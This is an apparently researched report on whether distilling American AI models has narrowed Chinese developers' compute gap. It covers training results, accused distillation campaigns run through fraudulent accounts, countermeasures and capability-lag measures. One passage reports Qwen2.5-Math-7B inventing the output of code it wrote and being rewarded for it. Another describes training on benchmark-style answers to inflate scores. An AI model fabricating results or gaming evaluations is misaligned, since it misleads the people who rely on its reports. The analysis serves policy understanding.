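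DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version on both. The comparison leaves out what DeepSeek spent on creating R1. This is realistic for a developer training on a rival's outputs, because the rival has already paid for the teacher model.

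A student needs much less data for easier tests than for hard ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on about 1,000 carefully chosen solutions. At 32 billion weights, the model fine-tuned on the small dataset matched R1's student on GPQA, at about 60 percent, and came close on maths problems of ordinary difficulty, with 87 percent against 91. On AIME it scored 37 percent, against 83 for R1's student. AIME has only 30 problems, so scores vary a good deal between tests (DeepSeek reported 72.6 for the same student), but this gap is too large to be chance.

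### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on the same maths questions. For most student models, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The scores are average percentages across three maths tests.

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
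|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not tested |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation in every case but one, and combining the two beat either alone wherever the group had enough compute to test it. Distilling before reinforcement learning added about one point or less for the Qwen models and 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma.

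Distillation did more to increase the share of problems that a student model could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to increase the share it solved on the first attempt. A student that imitates its teacher spreads its probability over all the ways the teacher might answer, including some that the student cannot carry through. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the approaches that already work, so distillation helps it by providing more correct attempts to build on.

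The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often wrote Python code and then made up the output. Because it often reached the right answer this way, reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's, but the two experiments used very different teachers. R1 was far stronger than any of its students and supplied 800,000 examples, whereas the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was only modestly larger than some of its students and gave one solution per question. A lagging developer that trains on the best American model's outputs is probably closer to DeepSeek's case. The newer experiment also gave the two methods unequal compute and covered only mathematics.

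### The compute behind 100 billion tokens

What does a developer save by getting a rival's model to write its training data? A dataset of 100 billion tokens is a reasonable example, because Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about that much from Claude. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a teacher the size of R1 needs

2 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Generating the dataset with R1 takes about 0.2 percent of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A teacher model ten times as large would need about 2 percent. Training a student model of R1's size on the dataset takes three times as much compute as generating it with R1.

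Generating 100 billion output tokens would take about 6,000 GPU-hours at the speed V3's chips reached in training. Chips usually run much less efficiently when they generate text. At a tenth of that speed, the work would take 60,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 at $2 an hour. Buying the same number of tokens at $15 per million, Claude Sonnet 4.5's price in 2025, would cost $1.5 million. A developer that pays this much wants answers that its own models cannot yet produce, rather than savings on generation.

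The calculation understates what it takes to produce a finished dataset, because developers discard many of the answers they generate and also use models to rewrite or filter other text. Lambert writes that Olmo 3's synthetic data took millions of GPU-hours. He regards paid access to models as one of the few ways a developer that can't get enough chips can add compute. To that extent, distillation gives a developer rented compute as well as helping it get more from its own.

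The larger saving is in the research and trial and error behind the teacher's answers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If a follower could skip all the rest, it would need about a tenth of the compute. In practice it can skip only part, because a model's answers do not show how its developer kept a large run stable, chose the network's design or built the tasks for reinforcement learning. A follower that needs fewer experiments should put a larger share of its compute into final runs, and Epoch AI looked for this pattern in company accounts. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Zhipu's did not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to settle the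 question.

Distillation also replaces human work. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. In his view, Chinese developers distil because it is much cheaper than hiring experts, and they could hire from China's large pool of experts if they could no longer get answers from American models.

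### How much it narrows the gap

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. It bases this on three pieces of evidence. Qwen models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for this case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

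None of these results measures how far distillation offsets a follower's compute disadvantage. Using fewer tokens or parameters does not necessarily reduce total compute in proportion, and the leader can distil models too, as Google does to make its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The mini models show how easily a developer can copy an existing capability into a smaller model, but they don't fully show how a follower builds a competitor to the teacher.

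Lambert and Millidge expect a smaller effect, mainly because reinforcement learning builds on the student model's own outputs. A rival's perfect solution may follow steps that the student would never produce, and it cannot show which of the student's own tendencies lead to errors. The student therefore has to generate its own attempts, which a purchased dataset cannot replace. According to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

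Published training recipes support this account. Lambert lists a single round of supervised fine-tuning for Zhipu's GLM-5, followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Training on another model's outputs gives the student model a start, but most of the later improvement has to come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

A developer can even do without that start. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from V3's base model using reinforcement learning and no worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, almost as high as R1's. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and Millidge acknowledges that the approach is less efficient. The base model's training data might also have included other models' reasoning from the web. To check whether this affected the result,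 DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small Qwen maths model released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The retrained Qwen model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson takes the opposite view in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* He argues that the growth of reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable, because Chinese developers can use American models as teachers instead of building all the training tasks themselves. Lambert and Brand reply that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so having a top American model grade them would be far too slow and expensive.

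Cost alone may not prevent a developer from using a rival's model to grade every attempt. Reading 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $3 million at $5 per million tokens, the input price that Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, but attempts by agents can be much longer, and the grader's own output costs extra. The number of requests is a bigger obstacle, since 30 million would be nearly twice the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies together. A developer could more easily use a rival's model to grade a small sample and then train its own grader on the results.

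Lambert thinks that distillation can gain a Chinese developer a few months in a particular area where American models are well ahead. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a three-month gain is equivalent to a compute saving of about 1.8-fold. For models that already get most of their skill from reinforcement learning, an overall saving of around twofold seems more likely than fivefold, with larger savings in narrow areas. This estimate is a judgement based on little evidence, and Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers.

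### Limits

A follower can learn only from models it can use. American developers could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, and Brand cites Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, as an example. Even an open release takes time to exploit, because the follower has to collect answers, experiment with them and train. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3. In his review of Kimi K3, he concluded that improper distillation from American models had contributed relatively little to it, if anything.

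The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve open reasoning datasets by replacing the answers of QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, with those of much stronger models. According to Lambert and Brand, these attempts have not reliably worked, and nobody knows why. A student model may learn more easily from some styles of reasoning, or its earlier training may suit a particular teacher. Chinese developers may have solved this problem privately, but then part of the gain comes from their own research.

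Distillation can also make a model look better than it is. A developer can train the student on the rival's answers to the kinds of questions that popular benchmarks contain, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Broad knowledge is harder to transfer, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse than their larger versions at recalling facts.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, which Lambert considers essential for good training data, and show customers a summary at most. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models still gained some ability from the summaries, and Javaheri and colleagues found that much of the remaining disadvantage can disappear after reinforcement learning.

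### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model that only imitated its teacher's typical answers would have little chance of surpassing the teacher, so developers are more selective about the training data. One simple method is to keep only correct answers. R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems on an average attempt, but solved 90.0 percent at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that can check the answers can therefore build a dataset of solutions better than the teacher's usual work. It can also combine several teachers, taking mathematics from one and programming from another.

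Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects results from groups that continued training R1's students this way. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 55.5 to 69.8 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter student's rose from 72.6 to 79.7 percent, a tenth of a point below R1's.

Lambert gives an example of a student model surpassing its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than its larger model, Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. Anthropic has not confirmed his explanation, and it had full access to both models, which a rival would not have. Still, the case gives some reason to doubt that distillation permanently limits a student to its teacher's level.

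Kevin Xu, an investor quoted by Lambert, suggests that relying on distillation could hold Chinese developers back because they might never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. DeepSeek and Moonshot's published research makes that unlikely for the strongest companies. Their difficulty is that they need their own compute for everything that lets a student model surpass its teacher, including a better base model and longer reinforcement learning.

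## The distillation campaigns attributed to Chinese developers

Between February and September 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused six Chinese developers of training their models on American models' answers without permission. MiniMax and Alibaba appear to have collected enough text to matter for post-training, but DeepSeek's recorded use of Anthropic's Claude models was tiny. The published evidence does not support the government's strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

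### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first of these developers to come under suspicion. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's paid service, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

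In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also pointed to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News. The same month, Google disclosed an attack on its Gemini models that involved 100,000 queries (Lawfare).

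Anthropic was the first to publish figures for individual Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. MiniMax made nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, mainly to collect examples of agents writing code and using tools. Moonshot wanted those too, along with examples of data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers, and rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

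Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions. It had compared internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The resellers also mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the figures for each company may be less exact than they appear.

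On 23 April the White House made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo to government departments that entities "principally based in China" were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models (Asia Times). He acknowledged that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A day later the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

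Anthropic attributed the largest campaign with a published figure to Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic said the operators were affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen.

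On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of developing K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He said Moonshot had used an internal platform built for the purpose (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added StepFun and Zhipu to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

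### How much text the campaigns produced

Developers train on tokens, so the number of exchanges means little without their length, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and compared the resulting total with the 20 billion tokens used for supervised fine-tuning of the open model Olmo 3. The table applies his assumption to each company, including Alibaba, whose campaign came later.

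| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 | 6.5 to 16 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 | 14 to 36 |

Lambert thought a fine-tuning dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable. By that standard, MiniMax obtained about as much text as a large developer could use for fine-tuning, and Alibaba obtained more.

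These figures could easily be ten times too high, because an agent usually sends the whole record of its work with every request. If it makes 20 requests and the record grows by 1,000 tokens each time, the average exchange is about 10,500 tokens long, but the whole job contains only 20,000 tokens without the repeats, or 1,000 per exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax obtained 13 billion tokens and Alibaba 29 billion, which is close to the size of Olmo 3's dataset. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also fits these lower figures better, if they meant it literally. Developers also discard many answers, so the final datasets were probably even smaller.

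Anthropic's figures are incomplete in the other direction, since they cover only Claude and only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

Even by the high estimates, the data taken was small compared with a developer's other inputs. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the most that MiniMax likely took from Claude. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 price of Claude Sonnet 4.5's output, MiniMax's estimated 130 to 325 billion tokens would have cost $2 million to $5 million. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025. Claude's answers may still have been worth far more to MiniMax than they cost, because they were better than anything its own models could write.

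### DeepSeek's small share

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, although it is the company that most people associate with distillation. Its 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with R1 to train its own smaller models. They would also have been of little use in reinforcement learning, because a large run involves tens of millions of attempts and Claude could have graded less than 1 percent of them. Lambert thinks that a small team was running an experiment, possibly without most of DeepSeek's training staff knowing, and that it had a negligible effect on V4.

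DeepSeek may have had less use for Claude. In early 2026 Claude stood out for its work as an agent, which Moonshot and MiniMax wanted. DeepSeek mostly asked for reasoning, and by then it could learn from its own strong reasoning models.

DeepSeek may also have used other American models more heavily than Claude. OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek in particular, and no comparable count of exchanges with OpenAI's models is public. The 150,000 exchanges are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek did not depend on Claude, but weak evidence of how much it used American models overall.

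### Testing the "critical core" claim

The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A company may collect a lot of data because collecting it is cheap, and the advisory does not compare a model trained with the data to one trained without it. Just Security, in an article that favours sanctions, noted in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The advisory added names and dates but no evidence on that question.

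Some of the dates are also hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant the several updates that DeepSeek later released under the same names.

| American model on the list | Release | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped |
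|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | March 2025 update of V3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | May 2025 update of R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2025 updates of V3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

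The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the exact names of any OpenAI products. They are probably GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

If "R1 and V3" includes the later updates, the list is possible, but it still doesn't fit the stated period, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the models used to improve M2, which MiniMax had released in October. The agencies may have meant an update there too.

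The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the first V3, and only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, among the models on the list, could have contributed to that model. The list also omits o1, the only family of reasoning models that OpenAI had on sale before R1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. The advisory therefore adds nothing to the case that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model.

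Other entries are odd for a different reason. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, run and use for training.

MiniMax comes closest to the agencies' description. Anthropic detected its campaign while MiniMax was collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Distillation is probably a routine part of MiniMax's model development, given how quickly it reacted. Even so, Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor in the post-training of the three companies Anthropic named in February.

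Anthropic supports export controls, so it has an interest in how people interpret these campaigns. It argues that observers wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which is only partly right. Training a model of R1's size on 100 billion tokens of another model's answers takes less than 1 percent of the compute that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so a shortage of chips limits distillation far less than it limits the rest of a model's training.

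### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The accusation about Kimi K3 is the most specific, and it can be checked against the dates when Fable 5 was available. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted it, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy it, and Anthropic disabled it worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and described it as performing "competitively" with Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available for a total of about 18 days by then.

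That was too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3, whose pre-training and main reinforcement learning must have been finished or well advanced by June. It was long enough for a small addition. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that pace, and at a cautious 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot could have collected 2 billion tokens in just over three days. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so the rule for training compute gives

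6 × 104 billion × 2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, this would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, or half an hour on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Cleaning the data and testing the result would have taken much longer than the training, but a determined team could have fitted in a late round of fine-tuning. Lambert's view that Fable came out too late to influence K3 is probably right about any large influence, but a small one is possible on these figures.

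The agencies go further and claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they don't give an amount. K3's results make it unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of its ability. According to The Information, K3 placed first, ahead of Fable 5, on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

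Moonshot could still have used older models. The advisory lists several earlier versions of Claude and GPT among its sources, and Moonshot had months to learn from them.

### Evidence from inside China

After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it occasionally called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This is consistent with training on Claude's answers, but it is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign because the web now contains many conversations with Claude that any developer might collect by accident.

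Chinese researchers have also described distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Companies now sell software that automates distillation and employ specialists to prepare the data.

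The projects Reuters describes are fairly small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before using it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

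A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard question and reuse it in training as often as they like. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

These documents show that Chinese developers distil American models, though some Chinese officials' statements might suggest otherwise. They are less useful for judging how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. Published projects with a few thousand examples are separate from the campaigns that Anthropic described, and companies have little reason to publish work that breaks a supplier's terms. Many of the government documents are about using distillation to put small, cheap models into factories. Beijing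 encourages this, for instance in a January 2026 policy package from eight agencies, but does not tell companies to use American models as teachers.

Reuters also reported disagreement over how much distillation has helped. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

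Neither side gave numbers, and all three spoke anonymously. More of the public evidence supports the developers' side. DeepSeek's savings from mixture-of-experts and R1-Zero's success without worked solutions can both be explained without distilling an American model. But distillation could still be the largest of several factors, especially in areas such as agentic coding, where good training examples are scarce.

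### Chinese replies

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended the technique. The commerce ministry first responded directly to the claims about K3 on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the United States had no actual evidence and pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models. This is a fair objection to the claim about Fable 5, but not to the claims about older models. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

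After the September advisory, the ministry went further and accused the United States of using security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly on computing power and data (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It also called the geographic restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

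American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude and does not offer it in China. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. According to Reuters, when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

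Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter, and did not respond to the questions about its research papers. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, in an expanded edition of its R1 paper. It wrote that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. That statement does not cover later models or data collected for post-training.

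### Countermeasures in 2026

American developers have tried to make distillation easier to spot and less rewarding. In February Anthropic said it had built software to recognise typical patterns, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill, and had tightened checks on the kinds of accounts that distillers most often abused. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. When it launched Fable 5, it said it might send some distillation-related requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead (AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*).

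In September, the three agencies similarly recommended that companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers. A company that alters answers risks giving worse ones to honest customers it has misidentified. The benefit is also uncertain, because Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can repair much of the damage to a student model.

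OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they share. The April memorandum committed the government to helping companies coordinate and to telling them what it knows about the campaigns.

The US government has been slower to punish anyone. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June. An interagency committee judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but the Commerce Department held off putting the company on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials also want to spare legitimate uses of distillation, which Kratsios said in July plays "a vital role" in open AI development (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The Institute for AI Policy and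 Strategy argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the April memorandum needed specific ways to hold companies accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

Lawfare doubted that the April plan would deter Chinese developers. The resellers they use belong to a much larger grey market that sells access to American models to ordinary customers in China, and dismantling all of it would be hard.

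The measures of early 2026 did not stop the campaigns. Anthropic announced its defences in February, and the operation it attributed to Alibaba began two months later. Within 45 days, that operation produced about 1.7 times as many exchanges as the three earlier campaigns together. Each fraudulent account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, compared with about 690 before. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how long the earlier campaigns lasted, but it does not suggest that the company was closing accounts before they were used heavily. According to CyberInsider, the September advisory also describes Zhipu taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

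Chinese releases did not visibly slow either. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot released K3 a month later and updated it to K3.1 Pro in November, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

These releases are a poor test of the newer defences. A developer can keep using answers it collected months earlier, and nobody knows how good the same models would have been with unrestricted access to Claude and GPT. K3.1 Pro came out only about two months after the agencies published their recommendations, so any effect they have would appear mainly in 2027 models.

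## What the measured capability lag implies about the size of the offset

The best Chinese models perform about as well as the best American ones did three to seven months earlier. If both sides had equally good methods, a tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of roughly seven to eleven months. The difference suggests that Chinese developers offset some of their missing compute, perhaps by a factor of one to five. The estimate is loose because the measured lag depends heavily on the test, and because hidden chips or faster progress can shorten the lag without any offset.

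### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the number of months since the leading models first performed as well as the follower's best model does now. The forward-looking lag is the number of months the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The first is measured between two past dates, while the second is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay written just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, notes that people who talk about the lag usually mean the backward-looking one.

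A capability lag can be measured as the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, or as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Suppose the leader is six points ahead on some scale and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The lag is four months by the first measure and six months by the second.

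For Kimi K3, the lag was much longer looking forward than looking backward. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. To look forward, the essay extended the trend of Chinese models to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected customers in April 2026. On that trend, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own steeper trend gave a lag of a little under nine months.

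The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, as Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Current measurements

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks. It works on the same principle as the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, and assumes that

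expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A statistical fit estimates the capabilities, slopes and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores, so no one has to choose how much weight a hard benchmark gets. American developers have made every model that has topped this index since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

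The company Artificial Analysis publishes two other indexes. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results, with weights that the company chooses and sometimes changes. Its Progress Index, which Raschka used, puts older and newer models on one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a more concrete measure, based on data from the American evaluator METR. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete in half of its attempts.

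Two groups look only at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs both short hacking tasks and long attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI uses a version of its index limited to cyber benchmarks, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Models that trail | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
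| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
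| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

Several rows cover open-weight models from any country, but the leading ones in 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

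The American and British governments also tested Kimi K3 together, but only on cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, the model started with some access to a deliberately vulnerable company network and had to complete a 32-step attack on it. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In another test, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

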